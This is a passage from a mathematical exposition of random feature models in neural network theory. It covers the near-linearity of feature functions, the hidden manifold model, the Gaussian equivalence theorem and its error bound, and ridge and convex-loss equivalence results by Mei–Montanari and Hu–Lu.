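Biases can also make the feature function less linear. *Pruning is Optimal for Learning Sparse Features in High-Dimensions* (2024) gives the Hermite coefficients of max(z + b, 0) in closed form. In the scaling used here, μ_1 is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below b, and μ_2 is the Gaussian density at b divided by √2. The linear coefficient is never zero, but for very negative b it shrinks faster than the quadratic one. At b = −2, a neuron is active on only 2.3 per cent of inputs, so μ_1 ≈ 0.023, while μ_2 ≈ 0.038. The linear share in the ReLU example at d = 100 then falls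 from 99.4 to about 95 per cent.

### Targets without a linear part

If g has no linear part, φ_g has none either, apart from small contributions through the length of the input. For a purely quadratic g, φ_g(w) = μ_2 w·Bw. If g is He_2(u·x), the feature function is a parabola along u and flat in every other direction. For g(x) = x_1x_2, the simplest parity-like target, it is a saddle:

φ_g(w) = √2 μ_2 w_1w_2.

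This is positive when w_1 and w_2 have the same sign and negative otherwise. The true parity of two signs, sign(x_1x_2), has the same leading term multiplied by 2/π. For the three-way product x_1x_2x_3, the feature function is √6 μ_3 w_1w_2w_3. With ReLU it is exactly zero for every w, because μ_3 = 0. Ghorbani and colleagues avoid this in their simulations by using the shifted activation max(z − 0.5, 0).

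A small linear part in g is enough to make φ_g mostly linear. With ReLU and g(x) = εx_1 + He_2(x_1), the linear and quadratic parts of φ_g have equal variance at ε ≈ 0.8/√d, which is 0.08 for d = 100. At ε = 0.25 and the same d, only 6 per cent of the variance of g is linear, but 91 per cent of the variance of φ_g is. The exceptions must therefore have almost no linear part, though symmetric problems such as parities easily produce such targets.

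For these targets the feature function is also very small, and this limits what the random feature model can learn. Ghorbani and colleagues consider unlimited data and p given neurons. Let V be the list of values φ_g(w_1), …, φ_g(w_p), and let U be the p × p matrix of the neurons' averaged pairwise products. The best achievable squared error is then

E[g²] − V·U⁻¹V.

The values of the feature function are therefore everything the model can use about g. Their proof implies that if g has no constant or linear part, the neurons can account for a fraction of its variance of order p/M_2 at most, or about 2 per cent for p = d = 100. (Once p is comparable to d², the quadratic parts of all the neurons add up to something useful.)

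In their simulation, the target is the sum of x_i² over the first half of the coordinates minus the same sum over the second half. This is the spread-out g from the earlier z² example, up to scale. For d between 20 and 100, the fitted random feature model did no better than predicting a constant.

Theorists sometimes want a nonlinear feature function. In *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) study polynomial targets of degree q that depend on only r directions of the input. Before training, they estimate the mean and the linear part of the labels and subtract both. They also initialise the network so that its output is zero, so the first residual equals the adjusted label and does not depend on the weights.

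After the subtraction, the gradient of φ_g for ReLU is 2μ_2Bw plus a remainder of order 1/d. Each neuron therefore moves in its own direction in the first gradient step, instead of along one shared line, and the leading term lies in the space of relevant directions. This term is about √d times smaller than the gradient a linear part would give, and the step uses a learning rate of order √d, up to logarithms. If the average second-derivative matrix of the target has rank r, the method needs on the order of d²r + dr^q examples, whereas kernel methods need about d^q.

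### Weights that are aligned or vary in length

Near-linearity depends on w being a typical random vector. When g depends on one direction u, φ_g is a power series in the overlap t = w·u, and the higher powers are negligible only because t is small. In the ReLU example, the quadratic term is 6 per cent of the linear one at t = 0.1, but 56 per cent at t = 1. Training can produce large overlaps, but random weights almost never do. At d = 100, the chance that |t| exceeds 0.5 is about one in ten million.

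*Learning a Single Neuron for Non-monotonic Activation Functions* (2022) studies the case where the target is itself a neuron, σ(v·x), with v of length 1. The expected loss of a trained neuron w of length 1 is F(1) − F(w·v), where

F(t) = μ_0² + μ_1²t + μ_2²t² + …

is the feature function of the target. For ReLU, F(1) is 0.5, while the linear approximation gives 0.409. If w = −v, the two neurons are never active on the same input, so F(−1) is zero, but the linear approximation gives −0.091. The curve is nearly straight around t = 0, where random weights start, and bends upward towards both ends.

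Some weight distributions are aligned with the target at initialisation. In another experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues place every weight vector along a randomly chosen coordinate axis, give it a random length s ~ N(0, 1), and fit the output weights to the target Σ_i (x_i³ − 3x_i). The error is well below that of a constant prediction, although ordinary random weights fail on cubic targets with this many neurons. With weights along an axis, φ_g is a nonlinear function of s that does not shrink as d grows. For Gaussian inputs and Ghorbani and colleagues' shifted ReLU, it equals 0.18 at s = 1 in every dimension. With isotropic unit weights, its standard deviation is about 0.013 at d = 50.

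A less obvious problem arises from the length of w. The Hermite coefficients that matter are those of the function z → σ(‖w‖z), so they change from neuron to neuron if the length varies, a difficulty *Learning a Single Neuron for Non-monotonic Activation Functions* also notes. The choice between spherical weights and weights from N(0, I/d) usually has little effect, but consider ReLU with g(x) = 1 + x_1:

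φ_g(w) = ‖w‖/√(2π) + w_1/2.

On the unit sphere, the first term is constant and φ_g is exactly linear. For Gaussian weights, ‖w‖ has variance of about 1/(2d), so the first term has variance 0.08/d, compared with 0.25/d for the linear term. Because both variances shrink at the same rate, the linear term's share of the variance stays near 76 per cent however large d becomes, although φ_g is still approximately Gaussian. More generally, a nonzero mean of g adds a nonlinear term with variance of about μ_2²E[g]²/d. The exact gradient formula in *Pruning is Optimal for Learning Sparse Features in High-Dimensions* contains the corresponding term, a component along w proportional to the mean of the target.

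The problem does not arise if the activation is odd, because μ_0 is then zero at every length, or if the residual has mean zero. With the squared loss, the label minus the prediction averages to zero over the training set if the model includes a constant term fitted without a penalty. With other differentiable losses, such a term makes the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction average to zero, but the average of the label minus the prediction is generally not zero.

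### Inputs with few effective directions

The formulas so far all divide by powers of d because the input has the same variance in every direction. Suppose instead that x ~ N(0, C), with tr(C) = d. The variance of a neuron's weighted sum is then w·Cw. Across neurons with w ~ N(0, I/d), w·Cw has mean 1 and variance 2tr(C²)/d².

Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, arrive at the same expression with w and x exchanged. They study a simplified version of transformer attention, where the inputs are isotropic and the vectors that define the tasks have covariance C. They require tr(C²)/d² to go to zero as d grows so that they can treat w·x as a standard Gaussian variable.

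The inverse, d²/tr(C²), acts as an effective number of directions. It equals d if all the variances are equal and 1 if a single direction carries everything. In that extreme case x = √d z e_1, where z is a standard Gaussian variable and e_1 is the first unit vector. The neuron's weighted sum is hz, where h = √d w_1 is of order one. For ReLU and g = z + He_2(z), the feature function is

φ_g(w) = 0.5h + 0.282|h|.

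The graph is two straight lines that meet at zero, with slope 0.78 on the right and 0.22 on the left. A linear fit explains about 90 per cent of the variance, and adding more input coordinates does not improve the fit. For tanh and g = z, the graph is an S-shaped curve in h that levels off near ±0.8.

If the inputs vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the linear share in the ReLU example is about 95 per cent, the same as for d = 10, even if the inputs have thousands of coordinates. Similarly, Ghorbani and colleagues expect that when inputs lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, the behaviour of random features depends more on the dimension of the subspace than on d, even if the weights point in all directions.

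## The Gaussian equivalence theorem for a fixed predictor

Data with few effective directions also motivated one of the early statements of Gaussian equivalence for neural networks. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, but their effective dimension is only about 14, as estimated from the distances between neighbouring images. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* introduced the hidden manifold model in 2019 to imitate such data. In this model, a random or trained layer of neurons turns a list of hidden variables into each input, and the label depends only on the hidden variables.

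### The hidden manifold model and its balance condition

The model draws hidden variables c = (c_1, …, c_D) from a standard Gaussian and computes the data as x = σ(Ac), where A is a matrix of generator weights and σ acts on each coordinate. A student network learns from x, and a teacher network computes the labels from c. The student uses x only through a few weighted sums λ, and the teacher uses c only through a few weighted sums ν. Physicists call these sums local fields.

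With the names changed, this is the random feature model:

| Hidden manifold model | Random feature model |
|---|---|
| D hidden variables c | input x with d coordinates |
| rows of A | initial weights w_j |
| N data coordinates σ(Ac) | outputs σ(w_j·x) of p hidden neurons |
| student's input weights, divided by √N | output weights θ_j |
| student's local field λ | prediction f(x) = Σ_j θ_j σ(w_j·x) |
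| teacher's local field ν | u·x, where the target depends on the direction u |

The aim is to show that f(x) and u·x are jointly Gaussian over random inputs. The test error then depends only on their means, variances and covariance, so it can be computed as an average over two variables instead of d coordinates. For example, suppose the label is the sign of u·x, the network predicts the sign of f(x), and both variables have mean zero. The error rate is then arccos(r)/π, where r is the correlation between f(x) and u·x, so a correlation of 0.9 gives an error rate of about 14 per cent.

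The central limit theorem suggests that f(x) is Gaussian because it is a sum of many terms. But the terms all depend on the same x, so the output weights could add up their small dependencies. The balance condition rules this out. In its simplest form, it requires

√d Σ_j θ_j w_jr

to stay of order one for every input coordinate r. Each of the p terms has size about 1/√p. If their signs are unrelated, the sum is about 1, but if θ_j always has the same sign as w_jr, it is about √p. The full condition places the same demand on sums with products of several output weights and several coordinates.

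Under this condition, the paper calculates the moments of the local fields up to fourth order and finds that they match those of a Gaussian. It leaves the proof for higher moments to future work. If the result holds, the activation affects the learning curves only through μ_0, μ_1 and μ_*, so even quite different activations give the same curves if they share these three values.

Random matrix theory already contained similar results, including Cheng and Singer's theorem on kernel matrices and work by Pennington and Worah (2017), Louart, Liao and Couillet (2018), and Fan and Montanari (2019). Mei and Montanari independently stated and used the same Gaussian replacement in their 2019 analysis of ridge regression. These results assume random generator weights and concern the spectra of large matrices built from many samples, or the errors of particular algorithms. The hidden manifold paper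 instead considers a few weighted sums, and its condition can also hold for fixed or trained generator weights.

### The theorem and its error bound

Goldt, Reeves and colleagues (2020), in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with two-layer neural networks*, replaced the moment calculation with a proof. (The final version of the paper has "shallow" instead of "two-layer" in its title.) The theorem takes the initial weights and output weights as given and makes three assumptions:

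- Every w_j has length 1.
- The activation is smooth, with bounded moments of the function and its derivatives. A Lipschitz activation, whose slope is bounded, is enough for a slower rate of convergence, so the theorem extends to ReLU.
- No output weight is larger than a constant times 1/√p, so no single neuron dominates the prediction.

The distance from a Gaussian is the largest gap between the average of h(αf(x) + βu·x) and the average of h under a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as αf(x) + βu·x. The maximum is over all α and β with α² + β² = 1 and all functions h whose second and third derivatives are at most 1 in size.

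The bound depends on the overlaps between neurons. Let ρ be the p × p matrix with entries w_i·w_j, and let ρ̃ be the same matrix with zeros on the diagonal. Write ∘ for entrywise multiplication, while squares of matrices are ordinary matrix products. Then define

M_1 = (1/√p) [μ_1² ρ̃² + μ_2² (ρ̃² ∘ ρ)],

M_2 = μ_2² (ρ̃ ∘ ρ̃)² + μ_3² ((ρ̃ ∘ ρ̃)² ∘ ρ).

For one prediction and one target direction, the distance is at most a constant times

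θ·M_1θ + √(θ·M_2θ) + (1/√p) Σ_j (w_j·u)² + (1/√p) (1 + Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j)⁴).

With several local fields of each kind, matrix norms take the place of the first three expressions.

The first two terms are easiest to understand from the proof, which swaps the neurons one at a time for the surrogate μ_0 + μ_1 w_i·x + μ_* z_i and adds up the changes. When it swaps neuron i, the rest of the sum depends on w_i·x, because the other neurons' weights overlap with w_i. The swap causes little error if this dependence is linear, since the surrogate has the same covariance with w_i·x as the real neuron. It causes more if the dependence is curved, because the real neuron has a quadratic part that can correlate with the curvature, while the surrogate's noise cannot.

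**Slope.** The leading part of θ·M_1θ is

(μ_1²/√p) Σ_i (Σ_{j≠i} θ_j w_i·w_j)².

The inner sum times μ_1 is the average slope of the rest of the network as a function of w_i·x. The μ_2 part of M_1 accounts for variation in that slope.

**Curvature.** The leading part of θ·M_2θ is

μ_2² Σ_i (Σ_{j≠i} θ_j (w_i·w_j)²)².

The inner sum is proportional to the average curvature, and the part with μ_3 accounts for how the curvature varies. There is no factor of 1/√p here, so keeping the bound small requires a much tighter limit on curvature than on slope.

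**Alignment with the target.** The third term is the squared slope of u·x as a function of w_j·x, summed over neurons. For random weights the sum is about p/d, and the term is small. If every neuron already pointed along u, the term would be √p.

**Sampling error and close pairs.** The 1/√p in the last term is the usual error of the central limit theorem for p independent variables. The fourth powers make the sum sensitive to neurons that are nearly copies of one another. A group of m identical neurons adds m(m − 1) to the sum, so the term still vanishes if m grows more slowly than p^(1/4). Goldt and colleagues note that earlier work in this setting needed either random features or a strict limit on the largest overlap between any two neurons.

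For random weights, the sum of fourth powers is about 3(p/d)². This sum divided by √p vanishes only if p grows more slowly than d^(4/3). The theorem therefore covers linear scaling but gives no guarantee for quadratic scaling.

The bound contains only overlaps, so rotating the input and all the weights together does not change it. The same rotation can change whether the balance condition holds. A network that has learned the target x_1 violates the condition in the first coordinate, because its output weights must align with the first coordinates of the w_j. If the target is instead an equal mixture of all the coordinates, the same network, suitably rotated, can satisfy the condition, although the theorem gives the same bound in both cases.

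Goldt and colleagues cite results by Sudakov (1978) and by Diaconis and Freedman (1984) showing that most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look Gaussian. In those results, "most" refers to projections chosen at random without regard to the data. To test particular weights, including trained ones, one can check that the output weights avoid directions in which the eigenvalues of the matrices M_1 and M_2 do not go to zero.

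### Random initial weights

If the coordinates of the w_j are independent and random, and p is proportional to d, all the eigenvalues of M_1 are at most of order 1/√p. The eigenvalues of M_2 are of order 1/p, except that if μ_2 is not zero, one eigenvalue is of order one, with an eigenvector that is approximately (1, 1, …, 1).

The exception arises because M_2 contains squared overlaps. The overlaps w_i·w_j have random signs and largely cancel in a sum, but their squares are all positive, with mean 1/d. For every neuron i, then,

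Σ_{j≠i} θ_j (w_i·w_j)² ≈ (1/d) Σ_j θ_j.

If the output weights mostly have the same sign, the contributions of all the neurons accumulate. This matters only when the coefficient μ_2 is nonzero. It is zero for tanh and every other odd activation, so the distance from a Gaussian is of order 1/√p without any further condition. For ReLU, μ_2 ≈ 0.282, and the theorem gives the same rate only if the positive and negative output weights nearly cancel.

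The paper requires the sum of the θ_j to be of order 1/p, but its bound needs only a sum of order one. Output weights of ±1/√p with independent random signs typically have a sum of order one, so they satisfy the weaker condition but not the stated one. If all the weights are +1/√p, the sum is √p and both conditions fail.

For ReLU with p = d = 10,000, the curvature term √(θ·M_2θ) is about 0.005 with random signs and 0.28 with equal weights. Making the network and the input larger together shrinks the random-sign value but not the equal-weight value.

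Even so, the sum with equal weights is close to Gaussian. The quadratic parts of its neurons add up to

(μ_2/√(2p)) (Σ_j (w_j·x)² − p).

Since the w_j point in all directions, Σ_j (w_j·x)² is roughly (p/d)‖x‖². This is nearly Gaussian because ‖x‖² is a sum of d independent terms. The linear-plus-noise surrogate fails for a different reason. Its noise is independent from neuron to neuron, so it omits the neurons' shared dependence on ‖x‖. For ReLU with p = d, the surrogate gives f(x) a variance of 0.34, while the true variance is about 0.42. A Gaussian model with the exact covariance of the features gives the correct variance. The extra condition for ReLU is therefore sufficient for Gaussianity but not necessary, at least with isotropic random weights.

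### Initial weights with a common overlap

The paper's other example uses deterministic initial weights, chosen so that every pair of neurons has the same overlap c/√p, where c is now a fixed constant. Such weights exist if d ≥ p. When p and d are similar, these overlaps are no larger than typical overlaps between random weights, but they all have the same sign.

Now the slopes accumulate as well as the curvatures. In the all-ones direction, M_1 has an eigenvalue of order √p and M_2 has an eigenvalue of order 1. Their other eigenvalues are of order 1/√p and 1/p, respectively. The distance is of order 1/√p if the output weights nearly cancel, and again it is enough for their sum to be of order 1. An odd activation still needs this condition, because the large eigenvalue of M_1 comes from μ_1.

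We can see what goes wrong by writing each weighted sum w_j·x as a shared Gaussian variable z_0, multiplied by s = (c/√p)^(1/2), plus an independent part. With equal output weights, the independent parts average out and f(x) contains

√p [μ_1 s z_0 + μ_2 s² He_2(z_0) + …] = μ_1 √c p^(1/4) z_0 + μ_2 c He_2(z_0) + ….

The second piece is a chi-squared variable shifted to have mean zero, and it does not shrink as p grows. For ReLU with c = 1 and p = 10,000, its standard deviation is 0.28, compared with 5 for the linear piece. The shape of f(x) approaches a Gaussian only because the second piece becomes small relative to the linear one.

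The shared overlap can also be larger. When d is much larger than p and the output weights cancel, the terms with M_1 and M_2 vanish if the overlap shrinks faster than p^(−1/4). In numerical tests with d proportional to p, Goldt and colleagues found that the overlap has to shrink faster than p^(−1/4). The fourth-power term in the bound is stricter still and requires the overlap to shrink faster than p^(−3/8).

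### The theorem in the weight view

The theorem holds the weights fixed and lets the inputs vary, whereas claims (a) and (b) concern the feature function over random weights. The two are closely connected. Remove neuron i from the predictor, and evaluate the feature function of what remains at w_i:

μ_0² Σ_{j≠i} θ_j + μ_1² Σ_{j≠i} θ_j (w_i·w_j) + μ_2² Σ_{j≠i} θ_j (w_i·w_j)² + ….

These are the same sums that appear in the error bound. Up to constant factors, the leading part of θ·M_1θ is 1/√p times the sum over neurons of the squared linear part, and the leading part of θ·M_2θ is the sum of the squared quadratic part. The theorem thus requires the quadratic part of the predictor's feature function to be small at the network's own neurons, but allows a much larger linear part. In this sense, near-linearity is a condition under which the theorem establishes Gaussianity over inputs.

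With random weights, the all-ones direction adds nearly the same number, μ_2² Σ_j θ_j/d, to the feature function at every neuron. Adding a constant does not make the function less linear, which is consistent with f(x) staying Gaussian in the ReLU example.

Reasoning in the other direction, from Gaussianity to linearity, is also possible. Let w be a new neuron outside the predictor, and suppose that f(x), u·x and w·x are jointly Gaussian. The covariance of w·x with f(x) is w·E[f(x)x] and its covariance with u·x is w·u, so both are exactly linear in w and typically of order 1/√d. A lemma in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* expands the average of a product of functions of weakly correlated Gaussian variables: a constant, then a term linear in the correlations, then an error of the order of their squares. If g is any well-behaved function of f(x) and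 u·x, such as the residual, this gives

φ_g(w) = constant + b·w + O(1/d).

This is claim (a), but the argument is only heuristic. In linear scaling, the theorem's error, of order 1/√p, is as large as the linear term b·w and could obscure it. The Hermite calculation avoids this problem because it does not assume that f(x) is Gaussian, but it does require g to be fixed before w is drawn.

### Output weights fitted to the same data

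A trained predictor raises the same difficulty for the theorem. The theorem applies to an input drawn independently of the output weights, so it can apply to a trained network on new test inputs. It can also apply throughout online training, where each step of gradient descent uses a fresh example independent of the current weights. In both cases, the weights must still satisfy the theorem's conditions, and this needs checking because training makes the weights depend on the w_j.

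The theorem gives no guarantee on the training examples. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and the network has enough neurons to fit them all exactly. Then f(x) takes only two values over the training set, even if it is close to Gaussian on new inputs. This matters because the training examples determine θ. To predict the test error, a theory must establish which output weights training produces and whether training on Gaussian surrogates would produce weights with the same relevant properties. The theorem establishes neither, because it covers only a fixed θ.

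In *A Precise Performance Analysis of Learning with Random Features* (2020), Dhifallah and Lu note that the equivalence theorem applies to fixed weights, and they conjecture a stronger, "uniform" version. Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model*, instead assume that fitted output weights satisfy the balance condition, then calculate training and test errors with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. They also fitted a model with logistic loss and sign activations, using d = 200 and n = 600. The formula, simulations of the original model and simulations of the linear-plus-noise surrogate agreed closely on both training loss and test error.

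Goldt and colleagues conjecture that the local fields for a new input are still jointly Gaussian in the high-dimensional limit even if the data come from a generator with many layers and the student's weights result from training, either online or on a fixed training set. They call this the *deep Gaussian equivalence conjecture*. The test error would then depend on the generator only through two covariance matrices, one between the data coordinates and one between the data and the hidden variables. The theorem supports the conjecture for one-layer generators and suitable weights, and predictions based on the conjecture also match experiments with trained image generators.

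*Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models* (2025) proves a deep equivalence principle for Bayes-optimal learning, which averages over all possible weights according to their probability given the data. In linear scaling, a network with L layers has the same optimal test error as a suitably tuned network with L − 1 layers, and repeating the step removes the nonlinear layers one by one. This result does not apply to weights found by minimising a loss. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) considers networks that fit the target's gradients as well as its values, and finds that the resulting variables are too correlated for the 2020 theorem to apply directly, even for fixed weights. For ordinary random feature models with odd activations, Hu and Lu proved later in 2020 that the equivalence still holds after fitting the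 output weights.

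## When the predictor is learned on the same random features

At the minimum of the ridge objective, each output weight θ_j is 1/λ times the average of r_i σ(w_j·x_i) over the training examples, where r_i is the residual on example i. If this average were linear in w_j, every output weight would be the same linear function of its neuron's initial weights. However, the average is over n examples instead of the whole input distribution, and the residuals depend on w_j because neuron j was included in the fit that produced them.

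### The remainder from a finite training set

To isolate the effect of a finite sample, suppose that the residuals are independent of the inputs, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average over the whole input distribution is then zero for every w, but the average over the training set is not. Write σ_⊥(z) = σ(z) − μ_0 − μ_1 z for the nonlinear part of the activation. Then

(1/n) Σ_i r_i σ(w·x_i) = (μ_0/n) Σ_i r_i + μ_1 w·[(1/n) Σ_i r_i x_i] + (1/n) Σ_i r_i σ_⊥(w·x_i).

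When the training set is fixed and w varies, the first term is constant. The vector in square brackets has a squared length of about d/n, so the second term, which is linear in w, has variance μ_1²/n. In the last term, the w·x_i are nearly independent because the inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the variances of the n summands add up to μ_*²/n.

For ReLU the two variances are 0.25/n and 0.091/n, so the linear part accounts for only about 73 per cent of the total, whatever n and d are. This equals the linear share of a single ReLU neuron's output, because each example contributes r_i σ(w·x_i), which is as nonlinear in w as the activation itself. A feature function is nearly linear because the nonlinear contributions of different inputs cancel more completely than the linear ones, but if the residuals are random, both cancel at the same rate.

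The remainder is a sum of n small, nearly independent terms, so it is close to Gaussian over random w. It is also almost uncorrelated with w. The training-set average is therefore approximately Gaussian but not approximately linear in w, so claim (b) holds and claim (a) fails. In the linear-plus-noise surrogate, the corresponding term is the training-set average of the residual times the noise, which is exactly Gaussian with variance μ_*²/n. The errors can therefore match, as in claim (c), even when the trained output weights are far from linear in the initial weights.

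Real residuals usually contain some signal. If the residual has a linear part β·x, the variance of the linear term increases by μ_1²‖β‖²/d, which is of the same order as the sampling remainder when n is proportional to d. For example, if the residual has variance 1 and half of that variance is linear, the linear share with ReLU is about 87 per cent at n = 3d and 99.3 per cent at n = 100d. The quadratic part of the feature function has variance of order 1/d², so it is smaller than the sampling remainder until n is comparable to d².

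### A neuron's effect on its own residual

For the squared loss, we can calculate the dependence of the residuals on w_j exactly. Train the model without neuron j, and call the resulting residuals r_i^(−j). These do not depend on w_j at all, provided that the labels do not. Putting the neuron back and minimising again gives

θ_j = a_j/(λ + κ_j), with a_j = (1/n) Σ_i r_i^(−j) σ(w_j·x_i).

κ_j measures how poorly the other neurons fit neuron j's output on the training set. It is the minimum, over the other neurons' output weights, of the mean squared error in fitting σ(w_j·x_i) plus λ times the sum of the squares of those weights.

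At linear scaling, κ_j is nearly the same for all neurons, so a neuron's effect on its own residual mainly shrinks its output weight by a common factor, λ/(λ + κ), compared with a_j/λ. This leaves the shape of the dependence on w_j unchanged. The shrinkage is not negligible, because although adding one neuron changes each residual only by order 1/√n, these changes are aligned with the neuron's own output and together alter the average by an amount comparable to the average itself.

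The residuals r_i^(−j) still depend on the training inputs, and this can change the linear share a great deal. Consider a ReLU network with many more neurons than examples and almost no penalty, so that it fits the training labels nearly exactly. The residuals are then proportional to K⁻¹y, where y is the list of labels and K is the n × n matrix of similarities between training inputs. In high dimension, K is approximately

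μ_0² + μ_1² x_i·x_k/d, with an extra μ_*² on the diagonal.

The eigenvalues of the matrix with entries x_i·x_k/d follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, so we can calculate the linear share of the output weights. At n = 3d, this share is about 86 per cent if the labels are an exact linear function of the input, but only between 5 and 6 per cent if they are pure noise. A linear function has only d adjustable coefficients, so it cannot fit 3d random labels, and the nonlinear parts of the neurons have to fit what remains.

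### Ridge regression learns the linear part

Mei and Montanari derived the exact test error of ridge regression at linear scaling. They wrote it in terms of a large matrix that contains the features of all neurons and examples, then compared the matrices before and after removing one neuron or one example. The rest of the matrix still depends on the removed neuron, because the other weights and the inputs have components along its weight vector. They therefore split every vector into a component along that direction and a perpendicular part. The components along it are few enough to handle explicitly, and the perpendicular parts are independent of the removed neuron.

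The result concerns inputs and initial weights drawn uniformly from spheres, and an activation for which μ_0, μ_1 and μ_* are all nonzero. Let F_1² and F_*² be the variances of the linear and nonlinear parts of the target, and let τ² be the variance of the label noise. The squared error against the noiseless target then approaches

F_1² 𝓑 + (F_*² + τ²) 𝓥 + F_*².

The functions 𝓑 and 𝓥 depend only on n/d, p/d, μ_1/μ_* and λ/μ_*². For a linear target, the first two terms are the usual bias and variance of the fit.

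The model learns none of the nonlinear part of the target, which gives the last term. The nonlinear part also enters the middle term, where F_*² adds to τ², so this part disturbs the fit of the linear part exactly as label noise of the same variance would.

For the ReLU example above, with n = 3d, many more neurons than examples and almost no penalty, the formula gives 𝓑 ≈ 0.028 and 𝓥 ≈ 0.32. If the linear part of the target has variance 1, the nonlinear part has variance 0.5 and there is no label noise, the error is

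0.03 + 0.16 + 0.50 = 0.69.

A constant prediction has an error of 1.5, and the best linear function of the input has an error of 0.5. More data would remove the first two terms but not the third, as long as the number of neurons stays well below d².

The proof assumes that the nonlinear part of the target is a random function with no preferred direction. Mei and Montanari tested fixed functions in simulations, using ReLU with d = 100 and n = 300. The targets were x_1 with label noise of variance 0.5, x_1 + (x_1² − 1)/2 without noise, and x_1 + x_1x_2/√2 without noise. In each case, the nonlinear part and the noise have a total variance of 0.5. The theory predicts the same test error for all three if the error includes the label noise, and the simulated errors were very close to one another over a range of network widths.

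It may seem odd that a network can fit every training label and still learn only a linear function. In the limit of many neurons and almost no penalty, its predictions on new inputs are those of ordinary ridge regression on x, apart from a constant. The coefficient vector β minimises

Σ_i (y_i − β·x_i)² + (μ_*²/μ_1²) d ‖β‖².

This penalty comes from the extra μ_*² on the diagonal of K, not from the training objective, and Mei and Montanari call the effect self-induced regularisation. On each training example, the nonlinear parts of the neurons fit whatever β·x_i misses. On a new input, which is nearly perpendicular to all the training inputs, their contributions almost cancel. A more nonlinear activation has a larger ratio μ_*²/μ_1², so at linear scaling it mainly shrinks the linear fit more strongly.

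With fewer neurons, the nonlinear parts increase the test error more. As the penalty goes to zero, 𝓑 and 𝓥 grow without bound at p = n, where the network has just enough neurons to fit the training set. The test error therefore peaks there even without label noise, and a nonlinear target raises the peak as label noise would.

Mei and Montanari also proved claim (c) for the squared loss when the target is linear, showing that ridge regression on the linear-plus-noise surrogate has the same limiting test error.

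### Replacing the examples one at a time

Hu and Lu proved the equivalence for a broad class of convex losses. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The inputs are standard Gaussian, and n, p and d grow in proportion.
- The initial weights are independent draws from N(0, I/d).
- The label is a function of u·x for one fixed direction u.
- The loss is convex and smooth in the prediction. The squared and logistic losses qualify, but the hinge loss, which has a kink, does not.
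- The penalty is strongly convex, like the ridge penalty.
- The activation is odd, with bounded first, second and third derivatives. This allows tanh but excludes ReLU.

Under these assumptions, the training error of the random feature model converges to a limit if and only if that of the linear-plus-noise surrogate converges to the same limit. Training error here means the minimum of the objective, including the penalty. The test errors also agree if the surrogate's minimum has a limit that changes smoothly under certain small changes to the objective.

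The proof follows a strategy that Lindeberg used in 1922 for the central limit theorem. It starts with the real features for all n examples and replaces them with Gaussian surrogates one example at a time, refitting the model after each swap. Because there are n swaps, each one must change the training error by much less than 1/n for the argument to work. Hu and Lu show that, up to powers of log p, the expected change per swap is of order p^(−3/2), so the total is of order 1/√p.

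To bound one step, they leave out the example to be swapped and fit the model to the rest. Let t be this model's prediction on the left-out example. When the example returns, the minimum of the objective, summed over examples, rises by approximately

min_z [ℓ(y, z) + (z − t)²/(2γ)].

Here z is the prediction after refitting. The quadratic term measures how much moving the prediction from t to z increases the sum of the loss on the other examples and the penalty. A large γ means the prediction on this example is easy to move. With the squared loss, the minimum is (y − t)²/(2(1 + γ)), and refitting shrinks the residual from y − t to (y − t)/(1 + γ). A neuron's effect on its own output weight has the same form, with κ/λ in place of γ.

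The value of γ is nearly the same for real and Gaussian features, which leaves the joint distribution of t and u·x to compare under the two kinds of features. The output weights used to compute t do not depend on the left-out example, so they can be treated as fixed when analysing it, and a central limit theorem like that of Goldt and colleagues applies. Hu and Lu prove their own version, whose error bound grows with the largest output weight.

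The proof therefore requires that no output weight become large at any stage of the swapping. It defines an admissible set of initial weights with three properties: different neurons have small overlaps, the matrix of initial weights has bounded norm, and the largest output weight in every fit is at most a power of log p times the typical size, 1/√p. Random initial weights have all three properties with probability close to 1. For ridge regression, the formula θ_j = a_j/(λ + κ_j) makes the bound on the output weights plausible, because |θ_j| is at most |a_j|/λ and a_j is typically of order 1/√n.

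Leaving the example out is essential. Hu and Lu trained a tanh model with logistic loss on labels sign(u·x), with d = 600, p = 900 and n = 1,800, and plotted its predictions on its own training examples. The histograms are visibly non-Gaussian, and more so with a weaker penalty, because the fit pulls each prediction towards its label. The equivalence still holds because fitting the Gaussian model distorts its predictions in the same way.

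For the surrogate, the test error depends on the output weights only through the variance of the prediction and its covariance with u·x. To compare the two models' test errors, Hu and Lu add a small multiple of each quantity to the training objective. The derivative of the minimum value with respect to each multiplier, taken at zero, equals the corresponding quantity at the fitted weights. The minimum values of the two models agree for all small multipliers, so these derivatives agree, and therefore so do the test errors.

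At quadratic scaling, replacing the features directly with Gaussian ones no longer works in general. Wen and colleagues instead replace them in two phases, with a partly Gaussian model in between.

Hu and Lu also compared the random feature model with its Gaussian surrogate in simulations with d = 200 and n = 600, varying the number of neurons p and averaging over 100 trials. One experiment used ReLU, the squared loss and a linear target. The other used tanh, the logistic loss and labels sign(u·x). In both, the two models' training and test errors were very close even at this moderate size, and they matched the theoretical curves for the surrogate.

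The theorem covers only odd activations, so it does not apply to the ReLU experiment. Hu and Lu regard this restriction as a limitation of their proof. For fixed output weights, the surrogate approximates ReLU features poorly when the weights mostly share a sign. The constant part of the prediction is μ_0 Σ_j θ_j and the linear target has mean zero, so a good fit must keep the sum of the output weights small. This probably explains why the problem does not appear in the experiment.

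The theorem extends the limit on what the model can learn to other losses. On a new input, the surrogate's prediction is

μ_0 Σ_j θ_j + μ_1 (Σ_j θ_j w_j)·x + noise of variance μ_*² Σ_j θ_j².

Whatever the loss, the only useful part is linear in x. But treating the rest of the target as noise needs more care. With the squared loss, only the variance of the nonlinear part matters. With the logistic loss, the exact shape of the relation between u·x and the label also affects the fit. Being limited to linear functions is no great handicap for labels sign(u·x), because a linear function is enough to separate the two classes.

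### Non-convex losses

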